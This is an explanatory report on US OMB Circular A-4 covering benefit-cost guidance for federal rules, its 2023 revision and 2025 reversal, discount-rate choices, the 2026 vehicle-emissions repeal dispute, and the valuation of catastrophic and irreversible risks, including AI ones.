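# OMB Circular A-4: the 2003 guidance, the 2023 revision and the 2025 reversal

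## What Circular A-4 governs, and how it was replaced and restored

Circular A-4 is guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, on how US federal agencies should estimate the benefits and costs of their rules. An agency that wants to limit a pollutant or require a new safety device in trucks must produce such an estimate first if the rule is large enough. The Circular sets out which effects to count, what to compare them with, and how to value effects that are decades away or may never happen. OMB issued it on September 17, 2003, and replaced it with a longer text on November 9, 2023. In February 2025 OMB restored the 2003 text, which remains in force in late 2026. The two versions differ enough in how they treat future effects, risk and the distribution of gains and losses that the same rule can pass a benefit-cost test under one and fail it under the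 other.

### How a rule passes through OIRA

The duty to analyse rules comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed on September 30, 1993, and every president since has kept. Before an agency publishes a "significant" rule, it must send the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), an office within OMB. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, or materially harm some part of the economy, the environment or public health. It is also significant if it conflicts with another agency's work, changes the budgetary effect of grants, fees or loans, or raises novel legal or policy issues. Agencies must do a full regulatory analysis only for rules that qualify because of their economic size or material harm. Other significant rules need only a lighter assessment.

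An OIRA desk officer reads the draft rule and its analysis, gathers comments from other agencies and White House offices, and meets with outside parties who ask. OIRA has 90 days for this review. According to OMB's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, that period can be extended by 30 days if the OMB Director approves in writing or the agency head asks. OIRA then clears the rule, usually with changes, or returns it to the agency. After clearance, the agency publishes the proposed rule, takes public comments, revises it, and sends the final rule back through the same review.

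OIRA is a small office for its workload. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, put its staff since 1990 at between 40 and 60 and its annual budget at under $10 million. John Graham headed OIRA from 2001 to 2006, and Paul Noe was his counsellor there. They calculate that a review that makes a single $1 billion rule 10 percent better returns ten times the office's annual cost. In February 2025, Executive Order 14215 extended the review process to independent agencies, which had long been outside it, with an exception for the Federal Reserve's conduct of monetary policy.

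### What a regulatory analysis contains

An agency proposing a hypothetical rule to require automatic brakes on heavy trucks would first explain why the rule is needed. Truck makers and buyers might not install the brakes voluntarily, perhaps because the people trucks hit have no part in the purchase. The agency would then set a baseline, which describes what would happen without the rule. If half of new trucks would have the brakes anyway, the agency wouldn't count the benefits or costs of those brakes as effects of the rule. Finally, it would estimate the benefits and costs of each alternative, such as a weaker standard, a later start or a label instead of a mandate.

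The agency puts benefits and costs into dollars as far as possible so that it can compare options by their net benefits, meaning total benefits minus total costs. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) warns against using the ratio of benefits to costs instead. An option with a higher ratio can have smaller net benefits. For example, an option that costs $10 million and brings $50 million in benefits has a ratio of five to one and net benefits of $40 million, while one that costs $400 million and brings $800 million has a ratio of two to one and net benefits of $400 million.

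Many benefits arrive years after the costs, so analysts use a yearly percentage, the discount rate, to convert future dollars to their present value, or what they are worth today. A higher rate gives distant benefits less weight. Agencies now use rates of 3 and 7 percent under the 2003 Circular, instead of the 2 percent rate in the 2023 Circular.

Some effects can't be given a dollar value, but Order 12866 requires agencies to consider them too. In the 2023 text, OMB cautions that the option with the largest net benefit in dollars may not be the best one if that figure omits an important effect. The agency should describe the missing effect as precisely as it can and judge whether it might change the ranking. It may also use break-even analysis to work out how large the effect would have to be for the rule's benefits to cover its cost. OMB notes that a good analysis can't be written by formula,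 which leaves agencies a good deal of discretion under either version.

The Circular does not have the force of a statute. Agencies get their powers from Congress, and a president cannot amend an act of Congress by order or circular. Under Order 12866, agencies should therefore choose the approach with the greatest net benefits "unless a statute requires another regulatory approach". A few laws forbid agencies to consider cost at all. Graham and Noe cite the Delaney Clause, which bars cancer-causing additives from food.

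A court can still strike down a rule because the agency's analysis is weak, but it does so under a statute, not the Circular. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a statute allowing "appropriate and necessary" regulation required the Environmental Protection Agency to give at least some attention to cost. Graham and Noe argue that *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, will push agencies further toward considering cost. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress may cancel a recent rule by joint resolution whatever the rule's net benefits. President Trump had signed 22 such resolutions in his second term by February 4, 2026.

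### The revision of 2023

White House guidance on regulatory analysis dates back to the 1980s, according to OMB's *Draft Circular A-4 Preamble*, and the 2003 Circular developed from a 1996 Clinton administration document. It remained in effect for twenty years under presidents of both parties. On his first day in office, in January 2021, President Biden asked for regulatory review to be modernised. The main steps came on April 6, 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14094 and OMB released a draft of a new Circular.

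The order raised the economic threshold for full analysis from $100 million to $200 million a year and required OMB to update the figure every three years. It also let only OIRA's head, rather than desk officers, call in a rule for raising novel issues. Richard Revesz, the law professor who ran OIRA for Biden, defended the higher threshold by arguing that inflation had reduced the real value of the old figure, which dated from the 1970s, and that agencies should focus their limited analytical effort on rules with large effects.

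Graham and Noe accept that inflation is one factor but think the diagnosis may be backwards because, in their view, agencies do too little analysis. They point to a survey of 106 major rules from 2010 to 2013, in which only two had fully quantified benefits and costs. They also cite an old Environmental Protection Agency estimate that better environmental rules had returned to society more than a thousand times what the agency spent on the analyses. Neither figure establishes where the threshold should be. The survey concerns the quality of analyses that agencies did carry out, and an average return on past work is weak evidence about rules between $100 million and $200 million, the only ones the change affected. But Graham and Noe fairly complain that Revesz offered no analysis of the value of regulatory analysis itself.

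OMB (2023) announced the 91-page draft Circular in the Federal Register on April 7, 2023. Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, compared the draft with the 2003 text section by section and found new or expanded guidance on subjects including the scope of analysis, distributional effects, uncertainty and discount rates. The public and other agencies commented on the draft, and outside experts peer-reviewed it. OMB issued the final text on November 9, 2023. In the notice announcing it, signed by Revesz, OMB (2023) stated that the new Circular "supersedes and rescinds" the 2003 one.

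The 2023 Circular took effect in stages. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* gives the start dates as March 1, 2024 for proposed rules and for direct and interim final rules, which agencies issue without first proposing them for comment, and January 1, 2025 for all other final rules. The Circular therefore applied to proposed rules for nearly a year but to ordinary final rules for only six weeks. For more than half of those six weeks, a new administration was in office that had frozen regulation on its first day. As a result, there is almost no record of how the 2023 methods would have worked in finished rules, and most of the argument over them has to rely on theory and worked examples.

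### The reversal of 2025

Three separate acts undid the revision, and accounts of it often run them together.

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked dozens of Biden's orders, including Order 14094. This returned the threshold for a full analysis to $100 million and gave desk officers back their say over novel issues. The order left the 2023 Circular in effect.

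Eleven days later Trump signed Executive Order 14192, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). Under section 6(b), the OMB Director "shall revoke" the 2023 Circular with all its accompanying documents and "shall reinstate" the version of September 17, 2003. OMB carried out this instruction in memorandum M-25-15, which it lists under the date of February 12, 2025. Some writers date the end of the 2023 Circular to the order in January, and others to the memorandum in February. February is the better date for the change in the guidance itself, because the order only instructed the Director to make it.

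Circular A-4 is easily confused with Circular A-94, which covers federal spending programmes, not rules. OMB revised both on the same day in November 2023. In OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025), dated April 8, the Director revoked the 2023 version of A-94 and brought back the 1992 version, a little after the same was done for A-4. OMB still publishes new discount rates each year under A-94, but its *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* states that these do not apply to regulatory analysis.

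### Ten repeals for each new rule

Order 14192, which restored the 2003 Circular, mainly sets up a budget for regulatory costs. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, unless the law forbids it. In fiscal year 2025, the total added cost of everything an agency finalised, including repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". From fiscal year 2026, the OMB Director gives each agency a yearly cost allowance, which may be above or below zero. In his first term, Trump had set a milder requirement of two repeals for each new rule.

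OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), issued on March 26, explains how agencies count costs and savings under the order. Agencies estimate costs using the methods of Circular A-4 and a 7 percent discount rate, and they may save unused credit for later rules. If ten repeals save $200 million and the new rule costs $150 million, the agency keeps $50 million in credit. Cost savings that agencies have customarily counted as benefits do not offset a rule's cost. A fuel-economy standard that costs $100 million and saves drivers $300 million in fuel would therefore normally count as a $100 million cost.

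The budget also leaves out all other benefits. Suppose a rule costs $150 million and prevents $1 billion of harm. Under the Circular, its net benefit is $850 million. The cost budget treats it the same as a rule that costs $150 million and does no good, and the agency must offset it with ten repeals that together save at least $150 million. Now suppose the repealed rules had cost $200 million a year and prevented $500 million of harm. The budget would show a $200 million saving from the repeals, while a benefit-cost analysis would show a $300 million loss.

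OMB's response is that Order 12866 remains the primary order on regulatory review and that Order 14192 "has no effect" on how agencies consider benefits. Agencies must weigh benefits against costs for repeals as well as for new rules, so in principle the harmful repeal in the example should fail. But a new rule must also meet Order 14192's offset requirement, which may block it even if its benefits justify its costs. An agency whose remaining rules are mostly worth having will find few repeals that it can justify, and so will have little to offset a good new rule. It can ask OMB for another agency's spare credits or for an exemption.

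The exemptions in Order 14192 matter for rules meant to prevent very large harms. The order exempts regulations on military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs or immigration functions. OMB reads the two security categories narrowly. The benefit-cost analysis must show that better security is the rule's primary direct benefit, and OIRA must agree that the rule either qualifies for emergency procedure or could not sensibly be held to the usual offset requirements. In other emergencies, the agency may act before finding regulations to repeal, but it must generally still find them afterwards.

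### The position in late 2026

OMB has not proposed a successor to the restored Circular. Its list of memoranda, which runs to June 24, 2026, contains nothing on Circular A-4 after M-25-15. The October 21, 2025 memorandum on streamlining shortened OIRA's review of deregulatory actions to a presumptive limit of 28 or 14 days, depending on their complexity, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025). OMB also told agencies to skip public comment when they repeal rules that are unlawful on their face.

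Some of the newest proposals from outside government concern which rules should need an analysis at all. The Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation* (2026) announced a paper for October 14 by Greg Leiserson of the Tax Law Center at New York University. Leiserson wants to end the requirement for tax and transfer rules, such as those on Social Security. He argues that the conventions of benefit-cost analysis make no sense for such rules and that applying them slows and distorts the work. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) excerpts a November essay in which Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant make the same argument. Policy has moved in the opposite direction, since Order 14192 also restored a 2018 agreement on OIRA's review of tax regulations.

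There are three main positions on the Circular itself. The Trump administration supports the 2003 text, which it restored without amendment. Revesz, who signed the notice for the 2023 text, has continued to defend the Biden-era changes since he left office, and his defence is the case for adopting that text again. Graham and Noe favour a narrower update of the 2003 Circular. They would have agencies report results at several discount rates, though not necessarily 3 and 7 percent. They also want the threshold for a full analysis restudied before it is changed, and would keep some of the 2023 material, such as its use of behavioural economics to explain why markets fail. They concede that they may be biased, because they helped set up some of the practices that the Biden administration changed.

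## The discount rate and effects on later generations

Agencies use the same formula to discount future benefits and costs under both versions of the Circular. A dollar that arrives in t years is worth 1/(1+r)^t dollars today, where r is the yearly discount rate. At 2 percent, a $1 billion benefit 30 years away is worth $1 billion/1.02^30, or about $552 million, today. The table shows the present value of that benefit at each of the disputed rates.

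| Discount rate | Arrives in 30 years | Arrives in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 percent (2023 draft) | $603 million | $185 million |
| 2 percent throughout | $552 million | $138 million |
| 2 percent, falling from 2080 (2023 Circular) | $552 million | $152 million |
| 3 percent (2003 Circular) | $412 million | $52 million |
| 7 percent (2003 Circular) | $131 million | $1.2 million |

A rule that costs $300 million today and yields a $1 billion benefit in 30 years passes a cost-benefit test at discount rates of 2 and 3 percent but fails at 7 percent. If the benefit arrives in 100 years, even a rule that costs $100 million passes only at the 2023 rates.

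OMB gives two reasons why a dollar of consumption is worth less later. If people keep getting richer, an extra dollar will matter less to them than it does now. People may also just prefer to have things sooner, which economists call pure time preference. Inflation isn't a reason, because analysts first state every amount in constant dollars.

### Where 3, 7 and 2 percent come from

OMB based the lower rate in the 2003 Circular on the return on US government debt. Someone who buys a Treasury note gives up consumption now for more of it later, at almost no risk. OMB therefore used the return after inflation to approximate the social rate of time preference, the rate at which society trades consumption now for consumption later. Ten-year notes had yielded an average of 8.1 percent a year since 1973, while consumer prices had risen 5.0 percent a year. The difference is 3.1 percent, which OMB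 rounded to 3.

The 7 percent rate is an estimate of the average return on private capital before tax, covering real estate and small businesses as well as corporations. OMB first made the estimate in 1992, for Circular A-94. The rate is meant for rules that mainly displace private investment. A factory owner who spends $1 million on filters can't spend it on machinery, and society loses what the machinery would have earned, including the share that would have been paid in tax. Agencies rarely know how much of a rule's cost reduces investment and how much reduces consumption, so they report net benefits at both rates.

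In the appendix to the 2023 Circular, OMB (2023) got 2 percent by repeating the Treasury calculation with newer data. It averaged real ten-year yields from 1993 to 2022. From 2003 onward it used inflation-protected securities, whose yields are already real. For the earlier years it subtracted consumer price inflation from ordinary yields, as it had done in 2003. The average was 1.7 percent, to which OMB added 0.3 points to switch from the consumer price index to the personal consumption expenditures index. The latter usually rises more slowly, and lower measured inflation means a higher real yield. This brought the final figure to 2.0 percent.

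The April 2023 draft proposed a discount rate of 1.7 percent. W. Kip Viscusi, a Vanderbilt University economist known for his work on valuing risks to life, preferred 2 percent. The higher rate reduces the present value of a $1 billion benefit 100 years away by a quarter, from $185 million to $138 million.

Economists who backed the lower rate could point out that OMB had barely changed its method and that the rate fell because real interest rates had fallen. Anyone who defends 3 percent because Treasury yields reveal society's time preference has to explain why yields after 2002 don't. The best answer is probably that 30 years is a short record. The 2003 estimate included the high real yields of the 1980s, the later one included the very low yields that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and the next 30 years may resemble neither period. OMB planned to recalculate the rate every three years,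 starting in 2026. The restored Circular has no such schedule, so agencies are using a rate based on data more than two decades old.

### The shadow price of capital

Dropping the 7 percent rate was the bigger change. In 2023 OMB still accepted that a rule can displace investment, but it accounted for this with a multiplier instead of a higher discount rate. Agencies were to multiply any cost or benefit that falls on investment by the shadow price of capital, which converts a dollar of investment into its value in consumption, and then discount everything at 2 percent. OMB's default range for the multiplier was 1.0 to 1.2. The low end applies to an open economy where foreign capital replaces any investment a rule displaces, and the high end to an economy with no foreign capital.

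OMB's example is a rule that costs $100 million in its first year and brings $50 million in benefits in each of five years. With a shadow price of 1.0, net benefits are $137.6 million. If the shadow price is 1.2 and the whole cost falls on investment, the cost counts as $120 million and net benefits drop to $118.0 million. If all the benefits fall on investment instead, each year's $50 million counts as $60 million and net benefits rise to $184.8 million. An agency that doesn't know where the effects fall can report the last two figures as bounds.

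At a 7 percent discount rate, the same rule would have net benefits of about $112 million, close to OMB's lower bound. The choice of method hardly matters over five years, but it matters a great deal over 30. If the rule that costs $300 million today and brings $1 billion in 30 years is funded entirely out of investment, a shadow price of 1.2 raises its cost to $360 million, and its net benefits at a 2 percent rate are $192 million. At 7 percent, the rule has a net loss of $169 million. An analyst using a 2 percent rate would have to multiply the cost by 4.2 to reach the same verdict, or by about 120 if the benefit were 100 years away.

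Such multipliers make sense only if investors would have reinvested every dollar of return, and the best argument for 7 percent starts from that possibility. With returns reinvested at 7 percent, $300 million grows to about $2.3 billion in 30 years. A rule that takes the $300 million out of investment to provide a $1 billion benefit in 30 years therefore leaves people alive then worse off. Critics of the revision object that an analysis at 2 percent can hide this loss.

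But people spend much of what their investments earn. Part of the 7 percent is payment for bearing risk, which the 2023 Circular deals with separately. The Council of Economic Advisers argued in 2017 that private returns also overstate the return to society when they come from monopoly profits or from harms that the investor doesn't pay for. OMB cited that argument in 2023.

OMB's 2023 method is sounder for long horizons. OMB had already called this shadow-price approach "analytically preferred" in 2003, but thought the multipliers too uncertain for routine use. They are still uncertain. OMB's main source for the figure of 1.2 was a working paper by the economists Richard Newell, William Pizer and Brian Prest, published three months before the final Circular. Agencies could also skip the adjustment if they judged that a rule had little effect on investment, and if they were wrong, the analysis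 would omit a cost.

### Discounting for people not yet born

In both versions of the Circular, OMB recognises that people may reasonably favour their own present over their own future, but that a society may not be justified in favouring itself over its descendants, who can't take part in the decision. The 2003 text still requires every analysis to use rates of 3 and 7 percent, though an agency may add a discussion of how a rule affects later generations. If those effects are important, the agency "might consider a further sensitivity analysis using a lower but positive discount rate". OMB mentioned estimates of 1 to 3 percent for such cases.

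An agency can therefore still report that a $1 billion benefit in 100 years has a present value of $138 million at a 2 percent discount rate, but it is not required to. If it does, it must also report the values at 3 and 7 percent, which are $52 million and $1.2 million. This permission does not extend to a discount rate of zero.

The 2023 Circular made a falling rate the default for the distant future. The reasoning comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, whom OMB had also cited in 2003. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. A benefit of $1 billion in 100 years is worth $370 million today at 1 percent and $8 million at 5 percent, for an average of $189 million. A single rate of about 1.7 percent gives the same result, while the average rate of 3 percent gives only $52 million. For a benefit 30 years away, the equivalent single rate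 is 2.4 percent. The equivalent rate falls toward 1 percent as the wait gets longer, because the high-rate case adds less to the average. This works only if rates are persistent, so that a low rate now makes a low rate later more likely. If rates varied independently from year to year, the highs and lows would mostly cancel out.

OMB applied this principle by simulating 100,000 possible paths for interest rates, each combining a slow random drift with shorter cycles and never going below zero. It averaged the discount factors across the paths, then worked out which yearly rates would produce those averages. The resulting rate is 2.0 percent through 2079 and 1.9 percent from 2080 to 2094, then falls in small steps to 1.1 percent for 2164 to 2172.

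Cutting the rate from 3 percent to 2 percent raises the present value of the $1 billion benefit 100 years away by $86 million, to $138 million. The schedule of declining rates raises it further, to $152 million, so most of the change for the next century comes from the lower starting rate. The schedule has a larger effect on later benefits, raising the present value of $1 billion in 2172 from $52 million at a constant 2 percent to $80 million.

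The 2003 text gives two arguments against a lower rate for later generations. The first is that a lower rate can make policy inconsistent, because a rule with early costs and late benefits may look better if the agency waits a year to analyse it. The 2023 schedule largely avoids this by tying each rate to particular calendar years, although the problem could return whenever OMB updated the table. The second argument is that if later generations will be richer, a lower rate is unfair because it makes people today pay to benefit people who are better off.

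That second argument is a good reason to discount dollars, but it doesn't determine the rate. Economists often write the rate as r = δ + ηg, where δ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Someone who thinks a person's well-being should count equally no matter when they are born will set δ at zero. With OMB's 2023 default of 1.4 for η and growth of, say, 1.5 percent, the rate is still 2.1 percent. With no growth it would be zero, and if a catastrophe left later generations poorer, it would be negative.

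Some critics would prefer a calculation of this kind because they think an ethical question can't be settled with bond yields. Treasury yields depend on how much people alive today want to save, on central banks and on foreign demand for safe assets, and it is hard to see why these should determine what the living owe to someone born in 2120. The objection applies to 3 percent as much as to 2, since OMB based both on Treasury yields. A market rate does spare officials from choosing δ and η, though, and it reflects terms on which the country can move consumption from one year to another. The 2023 Circular allowed agencies to build a rate from its parts instead, if they consulted OMB first.

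*The Social Discount Rate Shift*, by York Health Economics Consortium, explains that Britain already builds its rate from time preference and expected growth. The rate for the first 30 years had been 3.5 percent since 2003. On October 28, 2026, the British finance ministry changed the discounting approach in its appraisal guidance, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), which covers regulations as well as public spending. The headline rate is now 3 percent, according to the University of York (2026). York's Mark Freeman led the review behind the change with Ben Groom of the University of Exeter. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and they will review the rate every five years. The cut raises the present value of the $1 billion benefit in 30 years from $356 million to $412 million. Britain's new rate matches the lower of the two American rates,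 though it is derived differently, and is one percentage point above the rate in the 2023 Circular.

### The repeal of the vehicle emissions standards

A dispute in 2026 gives some idea of how much the discount rate matters compared with an analyst's other choices. On February 12, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. Officials said the repeal would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. FactCheck.org's *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* showed that this figure counts only avoided spending on vehicle technology and chargers through 2055 and leaves out the added spending on fuel and maintenance. The figure also depends on a 3 percent discount rate. At 7 percent, the same savings are at most $870 billion, about a third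 less.

The net result depends far more on how EPA counts fuel costs than on the discount rate. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) uses a central and a lower forecast of fuel prices, and calculates the result for each twice, once with all fuel costs and once with only the first two and a half years of them. With central prices and all fuel costs, the repeal loses $180 billion. *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the limit on fuel costs alone turns that loss into a gain of $790 billion, a difference of $970 billion at the same discount rate.

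EPA based the limit on evidence that car buyers will pay extra up front for only about two and a half years of fuel savings. If buyers are short-sighted, the later savings are still real and belong in the analysis. If buyers hold back because efficient cars are worse in other ways, those drawbacks may cancel the later savings. In half of its scenarios, EPA assumed that they cancel them completely. The agency called the scenarios "a form of a bounding exercise". But it also assumed that manufacturers would spend whatever was needed to keep performance constant, so the scenarios with the limit counted the cost of maintaining performance as well as a loss of performance.

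Suppose better technology adds $2,000 to a car's price and saves $200 of fuel a year for 15 years. The savings are worth $2,388 at a 3 percent discount rate and $1,822 at 7 percent, so the technology pays for itself only at the lower rate. The rate can therefore decide a close case, and a higher rate favours repeal because the fuel savings come after the purchase. Under the two-and-a-half-year limit, the savings are worth at most $500, and the technology loses about $1,500 at either rate. The limit has roughly the same effect as discounting the fuel savings at 40 percent a year.

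In *Correcting the Logic Behind the 2026 US Vehicle Emissions Standard Rollback*, published in *Science*, a dozen economists criticized EPA's assumptions. Their corrections turn the repeal's projected net benefits into a $670 billion loss, the lead figure in Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026). An Associated Press report in AgriNews, *Trump administration relied on flawed logic to justify scrapping vehicle emission rules* (2026), puts the total correction at $1.5 trillion and attributes it to fuel savings, the price of technology and mileage. The economists calculated that EPA counted only 23 cents of each dollar buyers would save on fuel. They also criticized the payback assumptions EPA used under Biden.

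That report's corrections do not include the discount rate, so the $670 billion does not measure the effect of OMB's rate change. The result also does not depend on climate policy. Antonio Bento of the University of Southern California, one of the economists, said the case for repeal fails even with the environmental debate set aside. EPA stands by its analysis and says it used established models and updated its assumptions about fuel prices and demand for electric vehicles.

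Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) reached a similar total, a loss of $710 billion, by a very different method. The research institute modelled only cars and light trucks, through 2050, at a 3 percent rate. Consumers lose $170 billion from the repeal because more expensive fuel outweighs the savings on cheaper cars, while manufacturers gain $864 billion in profit. Without climate damage, the repeal would produce a net gain of about $700 billion. It produces a loss only because the institute includes $1.4 trillion in damage from greenhouse gases, which EPA left out. The discount rate could decide the result, because much of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide comes decades after the car that emitted it is scrapped. A rate high enough to halve the $1.4 trillion would eliminate the loss.

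## Uncertain, catastrophic and irreversible harms

Many rules guard against losses that may never come, such as a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid. For these rules, an agency has to discount future losses to their present value and also estimate how likely the loss is and how much the rule would reduce that likelihood. The expected cost is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion has an expected cost of $10 billion, so a rule that halves the chance has an expected benefit of $5 billion.

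The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was already considering such risks in 2003. In its *Draft 2003 Report to Congress* (2003), OMB asked for comments on its guidelines for regulatory analysis and on the analysis and management of emerging risks. Much of the 2003 guidance on uncertainty remained in the 2023 text.

| Subject | 2003 Circular | 2023 Circular |
|---|---|---|
| Rules above $1 billion a year | Uncertainties "require a formal treatment" | Formal treatment "when feasible and appropriate" |
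| Break-even analysis | Agencies "should carry out" one if unquantified effects are likely to be important | Agencies may consider one; catastrophes are a suggested use |
| Risk aversion | Agencies should in general assume "risk neutrality" | Agencies should account for risk aversion where practicable and appropriate |
| Option value | Mainly a benefit of delaying a decision | Also a benefit of protecting something irreplaceable |
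| Time frame | Long enough for all important effects likely to result | The same, with a note on catastrophes and future generations |

On the first two subjects, the restored text is stricter. In a formal analysis of uncertainty, an agency uses data or a structured survey of experts to assign probabilities to a range of values for each uncertain input. A computer then draws from those ranges thousands of times, and the agency reports the spread of results as well as the average. Under the 2023 wording, an agency facing an unprecedented danger could easily have decided that this analysis was not "feasible". Both versions let agencies present separate scenarios without probabilities when the science is too unsettled to support any.

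In 2023 OMB added that agencies should not leave out an effect just because their estimate of it is highly uncertain. A few sentences later it told them to be "particularly careful when interpreting effects that are highly speculative". It didn't explain how to tell a highly uncertain effect from a highly speculative one. Supporters of a rule to prevent an AI catastrophe would have quoted the first sentence, and opponents would have quoted the second.

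### Risk aversion

An agency that assumes risk neutrality counts a 1 percent chance of losing $40,000 as a loss of $400. Most people would pay more than $400 to avoid that risk, which is why insurers can charge more than they expect to pay out. The certainty equivalent is the certain loss that a person considers as bad as the uncertain one. The 2003 Circular lets agencies depart from risk neutrality if they explain why. In 2023 OMB shifted much of the burden of explanation to agencies that ignored risk aversion, and it gave agencies a formula to account for it.

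Suppose a person's income falls to a fraction α of its usual level with probability p. The agency multiplies the expected loss by

([pα^(1−ε) + (1 − p)]^(1/(1−ε)) − 1) / (pα − p)

The top line is the certain fall in income that would leave the person as badly off as the gamble, and the bottom line is the expected fall. The symbol ε is the same measure as η in the discount-rate formula. OMB's default for ε is again 1.4, the figure it offered for income weights.

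For someone who earns $80,000, a 1 percent chance of losing half of it has an expected cost of $400 and a certainty equivalent of $635, about 1.6 times as much. With a 1 percent chance of losing nine tenths, the expected cost is $720 and the certainty equivalent is $2,946, about 4.1 times as much. But for a 1 percent chance of losing 1 percent of income, the certainty equivalent is only 1.007 times the expected cost, so most rules, which cost or save each person a little, need no adjustment. OMB also allowed agencies to skip the adjustment where people are already fully insured.

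The formula gives implausible results when someone could lose nearly all their income. A 1 percent chance of being left with a thousandth of one's income is equivalent to a certain loss of 29 percent of income. If only a millionth would be left, the equivalent loss is 96 percent. Hardly anyone would pay that much to avoid the risk, but any ε above 1 produces results like this because the value of the last few dollars then rises without limit.

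Martin Weitzman, whose work on uncertain interest rates lay behind OMB's falling discount rates, found the same problem for society as a whole. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, illustrates it with climate change. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that doubling carbon dioxide warms the world by more than five degrees. Under a normal distribution, there is almost no chance of warming above six degrees. Under a "fat-tailed" distribution, which makes extremes much more common, the chance of warming above ten degrees is more than 1 percent. Observers cannot yet tell which distribution is right. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that with fat enough tails and ordinary assumptions about risk aversion, the expected loss is infinite, and society should spend nearly everything it has on prevention. Analysts can avoid this result by capping the loss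 at the value of human survival, but the answer then depends heavily on where they set the cap.

Risk also affects the discount rate. Investors demand higher returns from assets that do badly in recessions, when they most need the money, and part of the 7 percent rate compensates for that risk. Some analysts would therefore discount any risky benefit at a higher rate. In 2023, OMB rejected this approach for rules whose benefits come in bad times, and named pandemic preparedness as a possible example.

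Two hypothetical rules each have an even chance of producing $2 billion in benefits or nothing, so each has an expected benefit of $1 billion. The first produces benefits only when incomes are 20 percent above normal, and the second only when they are 20 percent below. With ε at 1.4, a dollar is worth 77 cents when incomes are high and $1.37 when they are low, so the first rule is worth $770 million and the second $1.37 billion. A higher discount rate would reduce the value of both.

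Adjusting the discount rate for risk can have a large effect over time. OMB's 2023 guidance on federal spending added 1.1 points to the 2 percent rate for programmes whose benefits tend to rise with the economy. Subtracting 1.1 points instead, for a rule whose benefits tend to be larger when the economy is weak, would give a rate of 0.9 percent. At that rate, $1 billion in 30 years would be worth $764 million today, compared with $400 million at 3.1 percent. OMB did not recommend this adjustment for rules in general, because the link between a rule's benefits and the economy is hard to estimate, and it preferred certainty equivalents.

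It is harder to decide how much weight to give losses from AI disasters than losses from pandemics. An AI disaster would make its victims poorer, which is a reason to give the loss more weight. But such a disaster is probably more likely once AI has become very capable, when people may be much richer than they are today, so a dollar saved then might be worth less.

### Option value

When a decision is hard to undo and more information is coming, waiting can bring a gain that the OECD calls quasi-option value. Suppose a rule requires $100 million of equipment that nobody could resell. The rule has an even chance of preventing $300 million of harm or none, and a study will show which within a year. If the agency acts now, the expected net benefit is $50 million. If it waits, it imposes the cost only if the harm is real, and the expected net benefit is $100 million, ignoring a year's discounting.

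If the harm is instead $1 billion and irreversible, acting at once yields $400 million on average, and waiting for the study yields $450 million on average if nothing happens in the meantime. But if the danger, when real, has more than a one-in-nine chance of striking before the study ends, acting now is better.

The 2003 Circular mostly covers the first of these cases. OMB wrote that "a benefit can be assigned to the option to delay a decision", and told agencies to treat that benefit as a cost of acting immediately. Its example of irreversibility was a sunk investment. It also warned that "the costs of being wrong may outweigh the benefits of a faster decision". But in the same passage OMB told agencies to analyse the burdens of delay carefully, including harm to health, safety and the environment, so an agency can also do the second calculation under the restored text.

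OMB changed the emphasis in 2023. It gave exhaustible resources and endangered species as examples of irreversibility, and noted that the costs of deferring a rule's effects may be especially high when the rule protects against irreversible harm. A rule that preserves a natural resource also preserves uses of it that nobody has thought of yet.

Groups with different aims asked OMB for more real options analysis. *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* (2023), from the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, urged its extensive use, partly because agencies rarely consider how easy a regulation would be to revoke or what they might learn by postponing it. The centre's *Regulatory real options* cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 67.4 percent of US regulations have never been updated. That figure is limited evidence that regulations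 are hard to undo, since a rule may stay unchanged because it works, and the 2026 repeal of the vehicle standards shows that even very large rules can be reversed. Even after a repeal, though, companies can't recover what they have already spent on complying.

Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, asked for guidance on how to identify irreversible outcomes and value the options they close off in *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*. One of their examples is the release of a powerful AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A developer can publish withheld weights later but can't retrieve every copy after publishing them, so a rule that delays publication has option value. The rule also has costs, since researchers lose the use of the model during the delay, and OMB reminded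 agencies in 2023 that lost innovation belongs in the analysis even when nobody can quantify it.

### A break-even case for an AI rule

An agency may have some idea of how much damage a catastrophe would do but no good way to estimate how much a rule would reduce the chance of it happening. In such cases, OMB suggested in 2023 that the agency calculate how large that reduction would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs. Agencies can also do this calculation under the 2003 Circular.

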